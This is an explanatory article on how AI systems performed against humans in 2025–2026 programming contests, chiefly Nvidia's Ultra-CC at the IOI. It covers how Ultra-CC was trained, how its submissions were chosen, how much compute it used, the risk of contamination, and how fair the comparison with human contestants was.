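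Minaiev described the system as a model with a small harness, meaning a program around the model that lets it use more computation while answering. The model had no internet access and was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released that week. He said that six months earlier OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems.

AtCoder had offered a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen in each division to anyone who beat the AI and finished first. Nobody won it, and the organizers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards. Ficek and colleagues report that Nvidia's system outscored the best human contestant on the problems of the 2026 informatics olympiad a few weeks later.

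### What new problems rule out

If setters keep the problems secret and a model has no internet access, the model can't succeed by recalling or looking up the solution to the exact problem. It may still have seen an older problem with the same solution. Deng and colleagues found such older problems even for a new university contest.

This is a less likely explanation for the problems that no human finalist solved. The finalists have practiced on thousands of problems, and many would probably recognize one that closely resembled a well-known problem. A model may still have seen a similar but obscure problem, since it is trained on far more text than any person has read.

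The systems may also have succeeded by combining known methods, as Gemini did on problem C. Human contestants do this too, so it's no reason to discount a win against them. But it limits what the win shows about research, because someone has already solved each contest problem.

The human contestants and AI systems had the same amount of time but different resources. An ICPC team of three shares one computer, while Google ran several Gemini agents at once, each able to run code and build on the others' attempts. Working in parallel can greatly improve the odds of success. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one solution. The system must then recognize the correct program among the 300, and OpenAI's first submissions at the ICPC suggest that by 2025 models could usually do this. A win therefore shows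 what a model can do with a certain amount of computation, and a model with less computation might have failed on problems D and E.

Companies also choose which contests to enter. OpenAI entered only the heuristic division of the AtCoder finals in 2025, when its models were too weak for the other division. If companies skip contests where they expect to do badly, their published results will be better than their models' typical performance.

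OpenAI also sponsored the AtCoder finals in 2026 and, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, in 2025. This could be a concern if it influenced the choice of problems, but the organizers picked a heuristic problem meant to favor people, and two of the five algorithm problems were harder than anything OpenAI's team had seen from AtCoder.

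### When one entrant solves everything

The system scored 8,300 points, nearly twice tour1st's total, but that ratio depends on how many points the setters gave each problem and doesn't show that the system was twice as strong. A system many times stronger would also have scored 8,300, and this one would still have won with 5,800 if it had failed on E.

The ICPC result has the same weakness. OpenAI's system solved every problem, one more than the best human team, so the contest couldn't measure a larger lead. Google's system missed two problems, so its score gives more information about its limits.

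If two systems solve every problem, they can only be ranked by time. AtCoder ranks contestants with equal points by when they reached their final score, plus five minutes for each wrong attempt. In the 2026 algorithm final, this rule would have ranked two perfect systems mainly by how soon they finished their last problem. Speed is some evidence of ability, but a company can also increase it by running more attempts at once.

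Setters could add harder problems to separate the strongest AI systems from one another, but the same problems could hardly rank the human finalists. The best human in the 2026 final solved three of the five problems. If all five had been as hard as E, the 12 human finalists would probably all have scored zero.

### Do heuristic contests leave more room at the top?

A heuristic contest avoids this conflict in principle, because a weak contestant can earn some points with a simple program and a strong one can nearly always find a slightly better answer. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* gives the example of an old AtCoder problem in which a program must choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and plan the shortest route for them. There are roughly 10²⁰⁰ possibilities, so no program can check them all.

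Sakana AI, a Japanese company, worked with AtCoder to turn 40 such problems into a test called ALE-Bench. Sakana AI argues that pass/fail contest problems are close to saturation and don't measure persistence or learning from trial and error. In its 2025 tests, ordinary models that spent four hours improving their programs performed at about the middle of the human field. ALE-Agent, a system Sakana AI built around Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached the top 6.8%.

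With AtCoder's permission, Sakana AI also entered ALE-Agent in live contests. It finished 154th in one and, in May 2025, 21st of more than 1,000 in another. On December 14, 2025, a later version won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 against 804 human contestants. Sakana AI calls this the first known win by an AI agent in a major real-time optimization contest.

The contest lasted four hours. The problem involved machines that produce apples, machines that build those machines, and so on up a hierarchy. A program had to plan 500 steps of upgrades to make production as efficient as possible. The setters expected contestants to choose an overall strategy first and then refine it with simulated annealing, a standard technique that makes random changes to a plan. The program keeps every change that improves the score. It also accepts a change that lowers the score by d points with probability

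e^(−d/T)

where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. A change that costs 10 points has a 37% chance of acceptance when T is 10 and under 1% when T is 2. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the program escape from plans that no small change can improve.

On this problem, small changes were often not enough. Suppose a plan invests in one series of machines when another would produce more in the end. Moving a single purchase to the better series lowers the score, because one machine of that series is of little use alone. If switching takes five such changes in a row, and the program accepts each one 10% of the time, it will make all five once in 100,000 tries on average.

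ALE-Agent's winning program sometimes rebuilt a large part of the plan in one move. It also gave value to machines that were not yet running, which helped it find good starting plans. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, said the agent had gone beyond the solution the setters expected. The human runner-up, yosupo, also made large changes to the plan at once.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to struggle because solving it required insight from experiments. He did not find that insight in the agent's logs, and thought people were still better at that part. The agent had instead tried many variations, making 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, about 20 a minute, at a total cost of about $1,300. Sakana AI estimates that a person can revise a program perhaps a dozen times in four hours.

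Heuristic scores therefore partly measure how many attempts a contestant can afford. This matters most when comparing AI systems, since one developer may have spent more than another. A contest could reduce the problem by setting a budget or publishing each entrant's costs next to the scores.

A single win is also weak evidence of general strength, since each heuristic contest has just one problem and some problems suit an entrant better than others. After its win, ALE-Agent had an estimated rating of 2592, which would have ranked only 66th among active human contestants. Sakana AI had reported in mid-2025 that the agent did worse in two-week contests and on problems where simulated annealing was a poor fit. OpenAI's win in the two-day 2026 final suggests that longer contests help people less against AI than that result implied.

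The size of a win is hard to interpret too. Dębiak's 9.5% lead in 2025 can't be compared with a lead on another problem, because each problem has its own scoring rule. A 1% improvement can take minutes or days of work, depending on the problem. The best possible score is also usually unknown, so a small gap between two systems could mean that they are about equally good or that both are close to the limit.

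Dębiak's guess about the 2026 final suggests a more meaningful measure, which is the extra time people would need to match the AI's score. It still works when the AI has beaten every human, whereas a perfect score in an algorithm contest doesn't show how much more the system could have done. But measuring it would require paying strong contestants to keep working after the contest, and on some problems they might never catch up.

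## Nvidia's system at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics

In August 2026, during the IOI in Tashkent, an Nvidia system called Ultra-CC scored 535.4 out of 600 on the contest's six problems. The human winner, whom Xinhua names as Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. Nvidia ran the system before the problems were public, so it could not have memorized their solutions. But Ultra-CC was not an official entrant, and the olympiad did not supervise the run.

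Ficek and colleagues believe no AI system had previously outscored the top human on an IOI problem set. They describe Ultra-CC in much more detail than OpenAI has described its winning systems, and they measured the score after each stage of the work. Their results show how much the original model, extra training, repeated attempts and the judge's feedback can each contribute to a contest score.

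### Training on 22,000 old problems

Nvidia started from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active at a time. The training problems came from 16 families of competitions and from programming websites. For each problem, the researchers checked that known correct programs got the expected score and that known wrong ones failed. They also ran solutions written by another AI model to expose faulty tests.

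Another model, the teacher, then solved these problems and wrote out its reasoning. Ultra learned to reproduce these reasoning traces, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The general version of Ultra-CC trained on 477,642 traces from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with more traces for harder problems. In some traces, the teacher had to improve an earlier solution, which gave Ultra practice at revising programs.

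For the olympiad, Nvidia switched to traces from a stronger teacher, GLM 5.2. On the IOI 2025 problems, GLM 5.2 earned 66.0% of the points with one program per problem, and the version of Ultra-CC trained on its traces earned 59.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash earned 55.3%, and the version trained on its traces earned 50.7%. Ultra-CC therefore scored 8.7 percentage points higher with the stronger teacher, though both versions scored below their teachers.

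Nvidia did not train Ultra-CC with reinforcement learning on the new collection of contest problems because it would have cost too much at that size. But Ultra-CC started from a version of Ultra already trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. According to Nvidia's technical report on Nemotron 3 Ultra, the company merged several such specialized teachers into its general model.

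### How the system chose 50 submissions

Ultra-CC did not solve each problem in one attempt. It used a procedure called GenCorrect, which spreads the 50 submissions allowed per problem over five rounds. Each of the first four rounds works like this:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs, and the system discards those that don't compile.
2. The system selects ten programs with very different code.
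3. It submits them, and the judge returns a score for each subtask.
4. It adds the best score so far on each subtask, along with some of the earlier programs, to the prompt for the next round.

Suppose a problem has subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points. In the first round, one program earns the 20 points and another earns the 30. The IOI counts the best score on each subtask, so the system has 50 points. The system then prompts the model to choose a subtask that is still missing points, which here must be the third. The model may borrow ideas from the earlier programs or start again.

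To choose ten different programs, the system compares short sequences of code. It begins with one program and repeatedly adds the candidate c with the largest value of

min over programs z already chosen of (1 − similarity(c, z))

For example, suppose the system has chosen two programs. Candidate A has similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to them, and candidate B has similarities of 0.5 and 0.4. The smallest difference is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, so the system picks B, because A would nearly repeat the first program. The system then groups the other candidates around the ten it has picked and submits one from each group, preferring code that looks complete.

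None of these steps checks whether a program gives correct answers. For the first four rounds, the system leaves that to the judge.

In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 candidate programs for each problem. It also wrote 50 generators of test inputs, along with programs to check that the inputs followed the problem's rules. The system kept 100 valid inputs and ran every candidate on them. It then ranked the candidates with a scoring script the model had written and submitted the top ten. Nvidia adapted this step from GenCluster, which Samadi, Ficek and colleagues developed for the previous olympiad and described in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2026).

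Over the whole contest, this plan allowed up to 10,800 programs and 300 submissions. To write that many programs in time, Nvidia compressed the model by storing its numbers less precisely. Each chip then produced text 3.7 times as fast, but the model's average score on IOI 2025 with one program per problem fell from 59.4% to 52.8%.

Suppose the original model solves a hard subtask in 2% of attempts and the compressed one in 1.5%. The compressed model writes 200 programs in the time the original takes to write 54. The chance of at least one correct program is then 66% for the original and 95% for the compressed model. This helps only if the system submits a correct program, so the tests in the final round mattered.

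### Where the points came from

The table gives average scores by stage, out of 600, on the IOI 2025 problems. It covers the general version of Ultra-CC and a much smaller model, Nano-CC, with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active.

| Stage | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One program per problem, before contest training | 130 | 273 |
| One program, after fine-tuning | 280 | 304 |
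| One program, after reinforcement learning | 291 | Not used |
| First round of ten submissions | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| All five rounds | 468.2 | 502.0 |

Fine-tuning added 150 points for the small model but only 31 for the large one, which was much stronger to begin with. Rounds two to five added 158 points for Ultra-CC. Ultra-CC passed the gold medal threshold of 438.3 after three rounds, and Nano-CC passed it after four.

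The later rounds give the model 40 more submissions and 800 more programs per problem, along with feedback on which subtasks it has solved. The extra submissions seem to matter a lot. If the judge scored 200 independent programs for each problem, the best results on each subtask would add up to 505 points for Ultra-CC. The first round's 200 programs per problem would therefore probably have scored about 505 points too, but the ten per problem that the system submitted earned only 343.9. Some of the later gain may come from submitting more of the programs the model could already write. A run with 50 submissions per problem and the scores hidden from the model would help separate this from the effect of feedback.

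Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, came closer to separating the two. They ran gpt-oss-120b on the IOI 2026 problems with up to 50 submissions per problem. Its expected score was 240.49 without revisions, and it reached 334.6 when it could revise programs after seeing the judge's scores.

gpt-oss-120b scored higher still, 385.46, with advice from a second model called Arbiter. Arbiter reads a program, runs its own tests and explains any bug it finds, while the judge returns only a score. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of its diagnoses on other contest problems and found 83% correct. Arbiter's reviews don't use up submissions, so gpt-oss-120b could revise its programs before submitting them. The two methods used different amounts of computation, so the 51-point difference doesn't measure the quality of the advice alone.

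More attempts could not make up for Nano's lack of contest training. Before that training, its best results from 200 programs per problem added up to 272 points. After it, one program per problem earned 291. Neither feedback nor training can be given a fixed share of the score, because the value of each depends on the rest of the system. Ultra-CC was behind Nano-CC after the first round but gained 50 more points than Nano-CC over the next four.

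### What the small model's gain means

On LiveCodeBench Pro, with one attempt per problem, contest training raised Nano's score from 17.6% to 71.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from fine-tuning on 1.2 million traces from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last column of this table shows the share of the original gap between Nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash that Nano-CC closed.

| Test | Nano before | Nano-CC | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
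|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 17.6% | 71.6% | 69.5% | 104% |
| IOI 2025 | 21.7% | 48.5% | 55.3% | 80% |
| ICPC 2025 | 16.9% | 51.0% | 65.8% | 70% |

Nano-CC overtook its teacher on LiveCodeBench Pro but stayed well behind on the two olympiad-level contests. One possible reason is that LiveCodeBench Pro has many easy problems, which standard methods can often solve. Someone who looked only at that benchmark would overestimate how much of the teacher's skill the small model had learned.

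The result is also weak evidence about general ability. Before any contest training, the full-size Ultra model scored 72.6% on LiveCodeBench Pro, about the same as Nano-CC. Ultra is a general model with 18 times as many parameters, so the two could easily differ on other work. Ficek and colleagues tested the models only on contest problems, and acknowledge that their findings may not generalize beyond competitive programming. Shibaev and colleagues looked at the other direction and found that training on software issues did little for contest scores.

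The improvement was still real, since the researchers had excluded the test problems from contest training and Nano-CC got much better at solving them. But contest scores are a good guide to models' general ability only if developers have prepared the models for contests to a similar extent. Otherwise, a small specialized model can match a large general one on the benchmark and be much worse at other tasks.

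### Was it a fair contest?

Ultra-CC had the same two five-hour sessions and submission platform as the human contestants. It had no internet access, could run code locally, and could submit at most once a minute. But Nvidia used up to 760 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, while each contestant had one computer. Ficek and colleagues say the result compares whole systems under the same time and submission limits but with unequal resources.

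Xu told Euronews that he and other competitors needed more than two of the five hours to turn their solutions into code (Raxmatullayeva, 2026, *From code to reasoning*). Ultra-CC could write hundreds of programs at once, so part of its lead may come from faster coding. The result shows that the system could solve more of these new problems than Xu in ten hours, but not whether it had better ideas.

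Ultra-CC's 37-point lead in the live run was also smaller than the variation between runs. After the contest, Nvidia ran the standard version of GenCorrect five times on the same problems. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, a spread of 51 points. The lowest was just below Xu's score.

Whether such a score wins also depends on the year. At IOI 2025, OpenAI's system scored 533.29, almost the same as Ultra-CC a year later, but finished sixth, while the human winner scored 591.23, according to Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on IOI 2025*. The general version of Ultra-CC would have been 89 points behind that winner.

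The 2026 problems were harder for people than the 2025 ones. The winning score fell by 93 points and the gold threshold by 77. A Swiss contestant writes in Zhong's *IOI 2026*, a diary of the team's trip, that the second day was much harder than the first. She and a teammate describe four of the six tasks as interactive, a type on which *LiveCodeBench Pro* had found models weak in 2025. Nvidia's standard procedure still scored about 20 points more on the 2026 problems than on the 2025 ones, though the two tests may have used differently trained versions of the model.

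A computer judges IOI programs, so the lack of supervision matters less for the scoring than for the other rules. Readers have to rely on Nvidia's account that the system had no internet access and kept to the time limit. The company's mathematics system had more outside scrutiny in 2026, when it officially entered the International Mathematical Olympiad. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for gold. That run used about 4,800 GPU-hours, while the IOI run would have used 7,600 if all 760 GPUs had run for the full ten hours.

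Nvidia plans to release the competition model and the code for running it. Other researchers could then check whether it reaches similar scores, though the 2026 problems are now public.

### Other AI results on the 2026 problems

The Decoder expected OpenAI to target IOI 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a live result. The other AI scores in this table come from tests run after the contest.

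| Contestant | Scores from the judge during the attempt | Result out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | No | 600 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 600 |
| Ultra-CC, live run | Yes | 535.4 |
| Ultra-CC, standard procedure | Yes | 521.72 on average |
| Xu Qiwen | Yes | 498.27 |
| gpt-oss-120b with Arbiter | No | 385.46 expected |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 334.6 expected |

The two perfect scores come from tests by Vals AI, which ran models on three olympiads, including the 2026 one. A model can average 100% only by solving every problem in all three. Each model worked inside a general coding agent without internet access. It could write and run its own tests, but only its final version counted, so it had to decide when its solution was ready. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 24 minutes and $5.31 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 32 minutes and $6.50.

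Ultra-CC depended on specialized training, many submissions and the judge's feedback. By November, two general models could solve the whole problem set without that feedback. Specialized training can therefore make a weaker model competitive, but the strongest models don't need a system like Nvidia's to solve these problems.

Vals AI says that the 2026 problems came out after the models had finished training. That claim depends on knowing when each developer stopped training, which is unnecessary for a live run. Many models did worst on the 2026 set. They may have seen some of the older problems, but human scores show that the 2026 problems were also harder.

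### Learning from an archive or memorizing a test

Training on old contest problems differs from training on the test because it can teach methods that work on new problems. A model that has practiced on hundreds of string problems may learn that reading a string from the end often helps, while memorizing the solution to "Backspace" only lets it reproduce that solution. Human contestants also train on old problems, and Xu says he now studies how AI systems approach them.

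In the earlier formulas, memorizing a test problem raises the chance of recalling its solution, while useful practice raises the chance of finding a method for a new problem or turning that method into a working program. Either can raise a score on public problems, but only practice should help with new ones.

The IOI 2025 scores are more useful for comparing stages of Nvidia's system than for judging how well it handles unfamiliar problems. Nvidia kept the 2025 problems out of its contest training, but Nemotron 3 Ultra came out in 2026, after the problems were public, so its original training may have included them. Nvidia also used the problems to choose the teacher and the settings for the live run, which could make the chosen version look slightly better than it was.

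The live run in 2026 was a prospective evaluation, meaning the system was tested before the problems were public. Like the ICPC and AtCoder finals, it rules out memorized copies but not exposure to older problems with the same main idea. The archive of 22,000 problems may have contained some of these. Ficek and colleagues write that IOI 2026 needed no filtering for contamination, but this is true only of exact copies.

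Researchers could measure how much such similar problems helped by removing the ones closest to each 2026 task from the archive, retraining the model, and comparing its scores. If the scores stayed the same, the model probably relied on methods it had learned more widely. A large drop on one task would suggest that its solution depended on a few similar problems. Nvidia can't release its full training collection because of restrictions on redistributing other people's material, so outside researchers would have to rebuild much of the archive to run this test.
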